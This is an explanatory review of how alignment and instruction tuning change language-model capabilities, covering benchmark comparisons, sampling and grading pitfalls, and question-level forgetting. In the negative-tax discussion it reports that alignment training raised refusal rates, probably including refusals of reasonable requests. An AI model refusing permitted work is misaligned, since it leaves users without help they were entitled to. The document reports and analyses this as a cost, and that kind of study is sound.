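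$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A}\big(p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}\big)$$

Here $A$ is the set of tokens in the final answer, and $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at position $t$. Branching helps because a base model tends to answer immediately with a number, but an unusual first word can lead it to work through the problem.

Wang and Zhou applied the method to both versions of Mistral-7B, on GSM8K, multi-step arithmetic (MultiArith) and questions about whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

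| Test | Most likely answer: base / tuned | Branching: base / tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 9.9 / 31.2 | 25.1 / 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 / 37.8 | 45.7 / 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 / 62.2 | 66.0 / 73.5 |

The tuned version wins every comparison in which both versions use the same method. But when only the base version branches, it beats the tuned version by 45.7 to 37.8 on MultiArith and by 66.0 to 62.2 on year parity.

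The number of attempts also affects the comparison. Under pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ answers is correct, a larger $k$ favours whichever version gives more varied answers.

### A large test that favoured base models

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, reported surprisingly strong results for base models. In January 2026 they compared eight pairs, 16 models in all, ranging from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion weights. Each model had 20 attempts at every question (pass@20). They used four tests:

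- GSM8K, with 1,319 problems
- MATH500
- Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 competition problems altered so that memorised solution methods fail
- MedCalc, about 1,000 clinical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's details

Their results on GSM8K and MedCalc were:

| Model | GSM8K, no examples: base / tuned | GSM8K, 8 examples: base / tuned | MedCalc, no examples: base / tuned | MedCalc, 1 example: base / tuned |
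| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5 / 84.8 | 83.3 / 85.8 | 42.7 / 30.4 | 52.1 / 57.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 86.5 / 72.0 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 61.9 / 39.3 | 44.8 / 43.7 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.7 / 61.9 | 73.9 / 81.3 | 62.1 / 28.9 | 46.4 / 34.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.7 / 67.9 | 93.0 / 96.1 | 52.1 / 56.8 | 72.4 / 67.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.7 / 67.0 | 96.2 / 97.4 | 70.1 / 60.2 | 79.1 / 76.2 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8 / 58.2 | 95.4 / 91.5 | 51.7 / 44.9 | 61.6 / 42.5 |
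| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 96.6 / 69.9 | 97.1 / 95.8 | 63.0 / 65.8 | 79.0 / 74.8 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.9 / 67.6 | 97.9 / 95.8 | 76.2 / 70.1 | 89.4 / 74.8 |

Without examples in the prompt, seven of the eight base models scored higher than their tuned versions on GSM8K, and tuned Llama3-70B trailed its base by 32.7 points. With eight examples, that gap fell to 3.9 points and four tuned models scored higher than their bases. On MedCalc without examples, six base models scored higher, while Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.1 did better when tuned. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models depend on examples to reason well, and that the gains from tuning may not carry over to a specialist field.

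That would be important evidence of lost domain depth. However, the two versions did not take the test under the same conditions.

#### Different sampling

The base models used branching, with 20 different first tokens, while the tuned models used ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how often a model departs from its most likely token. At temperature $T$, the odds between two tokens become their original odds raised to the power $1/T$. If a model gives one token a probability of 60% and another 40%, a temperature of 0.05 changes the odds from 1.5 to 1 to $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,300 to 1. The tuned model will therefore often give nearly the same answer 20 times, while the base model makes 20 different attempts.

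Munjal and colleagues tested whether tuned models still win when base models get a stronger sampling method, and left matched sampling for future work. Their results can show which models win under those conditions, but not whether tuning reduced a model's ability to reason. The difference in sampling also affects the tests with examples in the prompt, where most of the remaining gaps are small.

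Lucky guesses may matter especially on MedCalc. Many answers to its diagnosis questions are small whole numbers, so 20 varied attempts could often include the right one by chance. Without examples, the smallest base model, with 0.6 billion weights, scored 93.3% on these questions, compared with 68.3% for the tuned Kimi-K2, which has 1 trillion. The same small model scored only 10% on dosage and 5% on dates.

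#### Different answer formats

The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a structured data format. The base models wrote freely, and a small language model extracted their answers. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the tuned Kimi-K2 scored 67.6% without examples, while the tuned Qwen3-0.6B scored 84.8%. Kimi-K2 is one of the largest models in the comparison and Qwen3-0.6B is the smallest. Eight examples raised Kimi-K2's score to 95.8%, so a problem with the format or the prompt is a more likely explanation for its low score than weak mathematical ability.

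The MedCalc prompts had a similarly large effect. The tuned Kimi-K2 scored 38.0% when the prompt asked for a direct answer and 70.1% when it asked for step-by-step thinking, with no examples in either case. That 32-point difference is much larger than the 6-point gap between Kimi-K2's base and tuned versions.

#### Repeated rows

The MedCalc results for two base models look like a copying error. SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B come from different developers, but when the prompt has no examples, their base versions score identically in six of seven categories and differ by less than a point in the seventh. They are also the only two base models whose scores fell when the prompt included an example. They account for the two largest base leads on the test, 22.6 and 33.1 points.

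Qwen3-0.6B's base scores with one example also repeat Qwen3-8B's base scores without examples in every category. Leaving out the affected comparisons is safer until someone confirms the figures. When tested without examples, four of the other five models score higher in their base version than in their tuned version, and the exception is DeepSeek-V3.1.

#### Different graders

Munjal and colleagues graded the MATH500 answers with two programs, a standard grader and Math-Verify.

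| Model | Standard grader: base / tuned | Math-Verify: base / tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.0 / 78.0 | 73.8 / 79.0 |
| SmolLM-3B | 72.0 / 86.2 | 70.2 / 81.8 |
| Llama3-3B | 29.0 / 67.2 | 33.6 / 64.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.8 / 73.4 | 83.0 / 83.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 88.8 / 78.0 | 85.2 / 84.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 52.6 / 59.8 | 53.2 / 56.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.8 / 95.2 | 86.0 / 89.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 93.8 / 94.2 | 89.0 / 88.6 |

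Changing only the grader reduces Qwen3-14B's gap from 10.8 points to 0.8 and eliminates Qwen3-8B's 12.4-point gap. Neither grading program is reliable. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both programs rejected the letter C when the answer key had it in brackets.

The gains from tuning in SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B are more convincing. With either grader, SmolLM-3B gains more than 11 points and Llama3-3B more than 30, even though the sampling favoured the base versions.

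With the standard grader, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 59.8% on MATH500 but 22.2% on the altered problems in Math-Perturb, and the other three large tuned models' scores also dropped. Munjal and colleagues give no base-model scores for Math-Perturb, so we can't tell whether tuning made the models more fragile or the altered problems were simply harder.

### A fairer comparison

A fair test would compare the two versions in four ways.

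1. **Two kinds of prompt.** Test each version with its own best prompt and then give both the same prompt. The first test shows what each version can do with suitable help, and the second shows how they differ on identical input. Researchers should choose the best prompts on separate questions and try equally many for each version. Otherwise the version with more tries gets an advantage from luck.
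2. **The same sampling.** Use the same method, temperature, number of attempts and token limit. If one version branches at the first token, the other should too. Because one temperature can still suit one version better, it helps to repeat the test at several temperatures. The results should include accuracy on a single answer as well as pass@20, so that readers can separate reliability from variety.
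3. **More than one grader.** Grade every answer with at least two methods, without telling a human or model judge which version wrote it. People should check the answers on which the graders disagree. Rules can work well if they test for mathematical equality: Hua and colleagues found that careful rules for MATH ranked models almost as consistently across prompts as a language-model judge did.
4. **A reading of failed answers.** Take a random sample of each version's failures and sort them by cause. A model may have lacked a fact, reasoned badly, refused, run out of tokens or written a correct answer that the software missed. Only missing facts and bad reasoning would suggest a loss of domain depth. When a test allows many attempts, some of the successes need reading too, because a correct number may follow from nonsense.

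## What RLHF cost and gained in the first large studies

The first large studies of RLHF disagreed about how much it reduced models' abilities. In March 2022, OpenAI reported that RLHF had lowered InstructGPT's scores on several language tests and that a change to the training had reversed most of the decline. A month later Anthropic, another AI company, reported almost no decline in its larger models. Researchers at Anthropic had already looked for such a decline, called an alignment tax, in models aligned without RLHF.

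### A test using only a prompt

For *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wrote 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, with an assistant that is always polite, helpful and accurate. They tested models with 13 million to 52 billion weights, comparing each model's results with and without this text in front of each test question.

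On two tests of writing Python functions, the prompt made the smaller models much worse and the models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights somewhat better. All of these models had extra training on code. On Lambada, where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy for models of every size. Changing the format of the questions affected the scores much more.

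A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so the small models can't have lost the ability to program. Askell and colleagues presume that the prompt confused them. If the same drop had appeared after training, it would have been easy to mistake for lost ability.

Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights by minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X))$, where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is ordinary text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. The trained model then behaves without the prompt roughly as the original did with it. This again lowered the Lambada score only slightly, but the researchers cautioned that more intensive alignment training might reduce performance more.

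### InstructGPT's losses

InstructGPT's training was more intensive, and the losses were larger. Ouyang and colleagues tested each version of the model on a set of public benchmarks. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter versions, with worked examples in the prompt except in the last row:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
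| DROP (counting and arithmetic from a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (does a statement follow from a passage?) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |
| DROP, no examples in the prompt | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

The plain RLHF model scored 17.8 points lower than GPT-3 on SQuADv2, 13.4 lower on translation and 7.5 lower on DROP, but 9.7 higher on RTE. None of these tests requires specialist knowledge, and the reading questions come with a passage that contains the facts. The original alignment tax was therefore a drop in reading and translation scores, which is different from a loss of domain depth.

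Ouyang and colleagues started RLHF from a different model than the one in the SFT column. It was trained on two passes through the example answers instead of 16, with 10% pretraining text in the mix, so even the "plain" RLHF model had a little extra training on pretraining text. We therefore can't subtract the SFT column from the RLHF column to get the effect of reinforcement learning.

#### Lost ability or different answers

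The size of the losses depended on how the researchers scored the test. When the model had to write its answer, plain RLHF usually did badly. Besides the three losses above, scores fell by 9.4 points on QuAC (questions in a conversation about a passage) and 14.4 on WSC (working out what a pronoun refers to). When the researchers instead took the option to which the model gave the highest probability, scores fell by 3.2 points on HellaSwag, stayed level on SST (judging whether a review is positive) and rose on RTE.

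So RLHF may have changed how the model phrased its answers more than what it could work out. SQuADv2 and DROP use an F1 score, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. One DROP question asks which age group in a city had the second most people, and the reference answer is "25 to 44". A model that replies with only those three words gets full marks. One that replies "The age group with the second most people was 25 to 44" gets 0.4 if we simply count words, though a human rater might well prefer the full sentence.

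This explanation is plausible but unproven, because writing a translation is also harder than recognising a likely sentence. Ouyang and colleagues' scores for written news summaries went up after RLHF, from 19.6 to 22.7, so writing as such was not the problem. (They print identical figures for a second summarisation test, which must be a copying error in at least one of the two rows.)

#### The pretraining mix

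To repair the losses, Ouyang and colleagues had the model keep practising on pretraining text while it learned from the reward model. If $J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta)$ stands for the usual objective, reward minus KL penalty, the new one is

$$\max_\theta\ J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, $D_{\text{pre}}$, and the added term is the pretraining objective, weighted by $\gamma = 27.8$. Training used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated during reinforcement learning.

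With examples in the prompt, the mix brought scores on SQuADv2 back to GPT-3's level and raised those on HellaSwag above it. It recovered about three quarters of the losses on DROP and translation. The mix doubled training time, but the whole RLHF run for the largest model still took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

The repaired model hardly recovered on DROP without examples, scoring 15.2 compared with 13.1 for the plain RLHF model and 27.5 for GPT-3. The SFT model had already fallen to 15.8, but with four worked examples it scored 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's score with examples. It could evidently still do the task, but no longer produced the expected kind of answer without them. Examples also more than doubled the repaired model's score.

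Mixing pretraining data into RLHF may help less as training continues. When the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version with this mix for twice as long, its SQuADv2 and DROP scores started above GPT-3's and then fell slightly below.

#### Why a stronger KL penalty did not help

The KL penalty is meant to keep the model close to where it started, but even raising it to a hundred times its usual strength did not fully restore performance on SQuADv2 and DROP, and the model's reward fell sharply. Ouyang and colleagues tested this on the 1.3-billion-parameter model without the pretraining term, using the original GPT-3 as the reference model and raising $\beta$ in steps from its usual 0.02 to 2.0.

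The likely reason is that the penalty covers only the model's answers to the training prompts, and few of OpenAI's prompts resembled a DROP passage or a French sentence. If an update improves brainstorming but harms translation, the penalty may not reflect the harm. A very high $\beta$ therefore stops the model from learning what raters want but does little to preserve skills that the prompts don't exercise. The pretraining term covers a far wider range of text, so the loss rises directly when those skills decline. Ouyang and colleagues also concluded that the pretraining data was critical to repairing them.

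### Larger models, smaller losses?

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a simpler training method. They first trained their models to respond as if they had been given a prompt, as Askell and colleagues had done, then applied RLHF without using supervised examples or mixing in pretraining data. They averaged accuracy over seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, two sets of school science questions and the trivia test TriviaQA.

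RLHF reduced the small models' ability, severely in some cases. The 13-billion and 52-billion-weight models scored higher than their base versions without examples in the prompt, and about the same with them. Bai and colleagues put the dividing line at roughly 10 billion weights. The one exception was TriviaQA, on which the large models did not beat their base versions. TriviaQA is the purest test of recall in the set, so this is the opposite of what we would expect if RLHF improved recall at the expense of depth.

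Bai and colleagues also gave ordinary RLHF, with almost no code in the conversations, to models that had extra training on Python. On HumanEval, which has models complete Python functions, small models got worse and large ones improved, the same pattern by size as before. For the 52-billion-weight model, they tried ten sampling settings for each version and kept the best, so the choice of settings, a common source of unfairness, was less likely to favor one version. The RLHF version still scored higher at every number of attempts from 1 to 100.

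However, a base code model given just a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. When the researchers put buggy code in the prompt, RLHF brought no advantage. RLHF seems to have made an existing skill easier to use without improving it.

#### Size cannot be the whole story

It is tempting to conclude that large models escape the tax, but InstructGPT's results point the other way. These are the points lost between GPT-3 and plain RLHF, with examples in the prompt:

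| Test | 1.3 billion | 6 billion | 175 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuADv2 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 17.8 |
| DROP | 3.8 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| French to English | 9.7 | 5.5 | 13.4 |

The largest model's scores fell the most on all three. They started higher and so had more room to fall, but by Bai and colleagues' account, the scores of a model that size should not have fallen at all.

The choice of tests probably explains much of the disagreement. Most of Anthropic's tests were multiple choice, while InstructGPT's worst losses were in written answers. Anthropic's multiple-choice questions also listed the options in the prompt, a format that Bai and colleagues say tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

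OpenAI also used a reward model with 6 billion weights for every size of language model, while Anthropic trained reward models with up to 52 billion. Bai and colleagues mention that the source of their human feedback may also have caused some of the small models' losses. They had collected it on answers from 52-billion-weight models, so the small models learned from comparisons between answers unlike their own.

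### GPT-4's exams

In 2023 OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams before and after RLHF. Its average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's ability. The comparison was fairer to the base model than most, because the prompts included worked explanations of similar questions. OpenAI left out the essay questions, where following instructions would probably have helped the RLHF model.

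Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, some of them by a lot. The percentages, together with the usual lengths of these exams, show how many questions lie behind each change:

| Exam | Base | After RLHF | Change in correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 | +4 of 40 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 | −3 of 44 |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 | +8 of 60 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local exam | 51.7 | 63.3 | +7 of 60 |
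| AP Microeconomics | 90.0 | 76.7 | −8 of 60 |
| AP Macroeconomics | 83.3 | 76.7 | −4 of 60 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 | −4 of 45 |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 20.0 | 32.0 | +3 of 25 |

The 10-point gain on the GRE amounts to four questions. The case for a real effect is strongest if the two versions differed only on those four. Even then, if each question were equally likely to favor either version, all four would favor the same one one time in eight. For the three questions on SAT Writing, the chance is one in four. If some answers also changed in the opposite direction, differences of this size would be even more likely to arise by chance.

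Even the eight-question changes may be due to chance. If 12 AP Chemistry answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 13, so we should expect about two such gaps across 28 exams.

The effect may vary by subject. Scores rose on both chemistry exams, by a combined 15 questions out of 120, and fell on both economics exams, by a combined 12 out of 120. But these pairs stand out only in hindsight, so a new set of exams would be needed to confirm the pattern. Mathematics scores showed no consistent direction, rising on GRE Quantitative and AMC 12 but falling on calculus, SAT Math and AMC 10. On MKSAP, a set of questions for practising doctors, the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

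The average is more reliable than any of its parts. The changes typically measured about 6.6 points, and averaging 28 of them reduces the noise to a little over 1 point. An overall gain or loss of more than about 3 points is therefore unlikely. A real loss of several points in one subject could easily be there, balanced by a gain in another. (Nor does a level average mean that nothing changed, since GPT-4's confidence became a poorer guide to its accuracy.)

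### Can the tax be negative?

Some people draw the stronger conclusion from these results that alignment training adds to a model's abilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 essay, gives RLHF as its main example. GPT-4 is better behaved than its base model and far more useful. All the leading developers adopted RLHF because they could not compete without it, including some that, the essay suggests, care little about alignment. The essay also quotes Bai and colleagues' finding that RLHF improved large models. It accepts that developers may still have to trade some performance for safety at the margin, but argues that a good technique can improve both over a model trained without it.

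The adoption of RLHF is good evidence that customers want it, but weak evidence about its effect on any particular skill. Jan Leike, who worked on InstructGPT, defines the alignment tax separately for each capability in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, so RLHF can make the same model worse at translation (a positive tax) and better at summarising (a negative tax). He thinks that standard benchmarks don't capture usability well, and that the tax on it is strongly negative because base models are hard to work with.

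In InstructGPT, adding the pretraining mix raised the translation score by 10 points and the SQuADv2 score by 18, but made little difference to which answers the contractors preferred. Human preference, the main measure of usefulness, hardly changed when benchmark scores fell or when they recovered. Askell and colleagues had found a similar limit to human ratings in 2021, when contractors rated the 52-billion-weight model about the same as the 13-billion one. The researchers didn't believe the two were equally capable and blamed the contractors' training and incentives.

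Leike also suggests expressing the tax in money by measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs when answering to match the base model. If it always has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which counts all four answers instead of the three extra ones.) The measure suits skills that a model shows less reliably than before. It works less well for knowledge the model has lost, because more attempts may never restore the score.

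A reader of the negative-tax essay objected to its baseline. Developers could use human feedback to train a model only for helpfulness, without rewarding it for declining harmful requests. That model might be at least as capable as the one they release, and it would refuse less. Compared with that model, harmlessness training could still carry a positive tax. The essay's authors replied that refusals are a small part of what RLHF changes. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because the gap between GPT-4 and its base model combines the effects of helpfulness and safety training.

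### What later reports show

Developers now rarely publish before-and-after comparisons that isolate the effect of RLHF. The reports that come closest show smaller losses than plain RLHF caused in InstructGPT, and those losses don't follow a simple pattern by model size.

The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of a cybersecurity model with 8 billion weights, which is below Bai and colleagues' dividing line. The developers gave both versions five examples per prompt on three tests of security knowledge, averaged ten runs, and found negligible differences. They dropped a fourth test because tuned models tend to answer at length even when the examples call for a short reply. This was sensible, but it removed the kind of test on which InstructGPT had done worst.

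Other small models did get worse after tuning. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compares six base models with their chat versions on tests built from specialist texts, and the base models generally did better. The chat versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B scored lower in every field. The study links this to the loss Bai and colleagues reported in small models. But its tests may exaggerate the loss, because they measure how well a model predicts the terms that belong in a specialist text, and base models are trained to predict text. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026), which also has the base model complete text while the tuned model answers in chat, reports a gap of 0.116 in the base model's favour.

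The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the clearest recent case of the suspected tradeoff. After training the models to reason, the developers added two more stages. One taught the models to answer with or without long reasoning, and the other was reinforcement learning on general tasks. Instruction following improved, and scores for knowledge, science and most mathematics and code changed little. But the reasoning mode got worse on the hardest tests, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The developers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks compromised the models' specialised skills, and they accepted the loss for versatility.

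The developers themselves describe this as trading specialist depth for instruction following. The trade depends more on the chosen mixture of training tasks than on the method itself. Olmo 3's longer reinforcement learning run improved both instruction following and AIME scores.

None of these reports addresses the objection about the baseline, which requires comparing two post-trained models, only one of which gets the alignment rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They trained one model with the company's standard reinforcement learning. For the other, they replaced 5% of the training data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution, and kept total compute the same.

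| Test | Standard RL | With 5% alignment training | Difference (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA (hard science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The alignment training lowered none of the four scores. Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no loss of capability, which is safer than concluding that the training improved the model. Honesty training would probably not make a model much better at software engineering, and two training runs can differ by several points by chance. The intervals for HMMT and instruction following are also too wide to rule out a small loss.

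The refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in ordinary conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where declining is often the right answer. In ordinary conversations, some of the extra refusals were probably of reasonable requests. This is the problem the essay's critic had in mind, and it wouldn't show up in scores on a science or programming exam.

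## Which answers instruction tuning gains and loses

GPT-4's average exam score barely changed during RLHF, but its scores on individual exams rose and fell. The same can happen with the questions in a single exam. A model that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after post-training may have got the same 70 right each time, or it may have lost 30 of them and gained the 30 it had missed before.

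Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. After a correction for guessing, the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights lost correct answers on 10.8% of questions across a wide set of tests and gained them on 11.4%. The average rose by only 0.6 points, but more than a fifth of the answers changed. The researchers argue that learning the name of one US president does not make up for forgetting another. Similarly, a model that a law firm has checked on its own kinds of question can get worse at them while its average score stays the same.

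### Counting lost and gained answers

Let $a_i$ be 1 if the model answers question $i$ correctly and 0 if it does not. Over $N$ questions, forgetting ($F$) and backward transfer ($BT$) are

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=1,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=0\}, \qquad BT = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{a_i^{\text{pre}}=0,\ a_i^{\text{post}}=1\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The change in average accuracy is $BT - F$, so accuracy alone is not enough to calculate either number. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) divides the lost answers by the number that were right at the start, which gives the share of the original ability that was lost. If a model had 80 right answers out of 100 and lost 15, forgetting is 15% of all questions by the first measure and about 19% of the originally right answers by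 the second.

Harmon and colleagues split their benchmarks into about 100 smaller tests and sorted these into groups such as logic, culture and mathematics. They prompted base models with worked examples, and tuned models with their chat template and an instruction to reason step by step. They sampled all answers at a temperature of 0.6 and repeated each test at least three times.

### The correction for guessing

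Most of the tests were multiple choice, where a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards without any loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random from the $k$ options. Each lucky guess then comes with $k-1$ unlucky ones on average, so a model with accuracy $\bar a$ has guessed right on a fraction $(1-\bar a)/(k-1)$ of the questions. They multiply this by the error rate after training to estimate how many answers were lost by chance:

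$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-\bar a^{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-\bar a^{\text{post}})$$

The researchers' formula gives the same number for answers gained by chance as for answers lost by chance, so the correction lowers both counts equally. It does not affect the net change, except where a count would fall below zero and the researchers set it to zero.

Suppose accuracy on a test with four options falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of answers lost and 5% gained. Lucky guesses made up about 6.7% of the answers before training, a third of the 20% error rate. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives 2%. Subtracting 2% from both figures leaves 13% lost and 3% gained.

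#### Why the correction is too small

A model whose knowledge has not changed should show no forgetting after the correction. By the same assumptions, a model that scores 80% on four-option questions knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses on the other 26.7%. If it takes the test again and guesses afresh, each guessed question has a $\frac14 \times \frac34$ chance of going from right to wrong, or 5% of the whole test. The formula subtracts only $0.2 \times 0.2/3$, or 1.3%, so the model would seem to have forgotten 3.7% of the answers and learned another 3.7%.

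The formula's second factor is wrong. A lucky guess has a 75% chance of going wrong later if the model still doesn't know the answer, but the formula uses 20% in this case, the same as for any other question. The formula is right only for a model that guesses on every question, and it removes a smaller share of the noise as models get better.

Real models may repeat the same wrong guess instead of guessing afresh, though, which would produce fewer chance flips. INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, gives a rough idea of the actual noise because Harmon and colleagues suspect that its reinforcement learning left it largely unchanged. It lost 1.3% of its answers and gained 1.4%. If every question had four options, fresh guessing at its level of accuracy would leave about 3% in each direction after the correction. A weaker model that answers less consistently could well be noisier.

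The researchers also checked their correction by counting only questions on which two runs agreed before training and two runs agreed after it. In the example above, this would cut the chance losses from 5% to about 1%. The two measures were strongly correlated across tests, and the overall pattern hardly changed. This supports the ranking of models and subjects more than the exact percentages, because correlated measures can still give losses of different sizes.

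Running the same model twice would measure the noise directly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a check of this kind, comparing two samples from one model, where the true effect is zero. With such runs, the correction needs no assumption about how models guess. Let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the chances that the model answers question $i$ correctly before and after training, and let $R_{\text{pre}}$ and $R_{\text{post}}$ be the fractions of answers that go from right to wrong when each version simply repeats the test. On average over independent runs,

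$$F + BT - R_{\text{pre}} - R_{\text{post}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-q_i)^2$$

The right-hand side is zero when no question has become easier or harder for the model, as in the example, where it is $5 + 5 - 5 - 5 = 0$. Harmon and colleagues kept the results of their repeated runs for every question, so they already have the data for this calculation.

### Large gains in mathematics, losses in culture and knowledge

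The clearest results by size come from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. For the models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, the table gives the percentage of answers lost and gained from the base version to the instruction-tuned one, after the correction for guessing.

| Group of tests | Lost: 3B / 7B / 14B / 32B | Gained: 3B / 7B / 14B / 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, multiple choice | 7.7 / 4.2 / 6.2 / 4.5 | 18.9 / 19.0 / 17.8 / 15.9 |
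| Mathematics, written answers | 2.5 / 2.6 / 2.8 / 3.9 | 14.9 / 18.7 / 21.6 / 18.6 |
| Logic | 10.9 / 8.4 / 5.5 / 4.6 | 10.2 / 14.6 / 13.3 / 9.0 |
| Science and technology | 6.5 / 5.4 / 4.5 / 4.4 | 11.4 / 11.9 / 10.4 / 9.5 |
| Common sense | 7.0 / 5.4 / 3.9 / 3.7 | 10.8 / 17.5 / 8.7 / 7.5 |
| Liberal arts | 8.7 / 6.6 / 5.3 / 5.3 | 7.2 / 5.7 / 5.6 / 4.6 |
| Language | 8.7 / 9.2 / 9.5 / 8.6 | 7.7 / 8.3 / 7.2 / 8.3 |
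| Culture | 11.7 / 16.5 / 14.0 / 15.2 | 7.9 / 5.2 / 5.3 / 3.0 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 15.0 / 23.4 / 15.3 | 13.3 / 7.5 / 5.1 / 7.7 |
| All tests | 8.5 / 8.2 / 8.0 / 6.7 | 10.5 / 11.0 / 8.9 / 8.2 |

Instruction tuning gained far more mathematics answers than it lost at every model size. It lost more culture answers than it gained at every size, and more knowledge answers than it gained in all but the smallest model. The same pattern was stronger in the Llama model, which lost 25.3% of its culture answers and gained 3.9%, and lost 20.6% of its knowledge answers and gained 10.8%.

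Science and technology, a group that includes physics, computing and the medical subjects in MMLU, gained about twice as many answers as it lost. Liberal arts, which includes professional law, gained and lost nearly equal numbers. If anything, the results look like a loss of general facts alongside a gain in technical reasoning, not the suspected trade of specialist depth for instruction following and recall.

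However, the tests in the two losing groups are a poor match for the groups' names. "Culture" has only two tasks, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and recommending a film to someone who liked certain others. "Knowledge" combines two sets of general factual questions with counting objects in a list and answering questions about short stories. A model could lose points on "Knowledge" by counting or reading badly, so direct tests of recall are better evidence about its factual knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests partly by similar trends in their gains and losses, which makes the differences between groups look sharper than they would if the groups had been chosen beforehand.

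We also cannot attribute the losses to supervised fine-tuning alone, because the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were then trained on human or automated preferences before release.

#### Does size protect a model?

Harmon and colleagues conclude that larger models forget less after instruction tuning. Their results support this for common sense, where forgetting fell from 7.0% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 3.7% in the largest, and for logic, liberal arts and science, but not for culture or for language, where forgetting stayed flat. In the knowledge group, forgetting was 6.8%, 15.0%, 23.4% and 15.3% across the four sizes. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, a related family for programming, showed a similar pattern. As model size increased, total forgetting fell from 13.0% to 8.4%, while knowledge forgetting rose from 12.6% to 17.6%.

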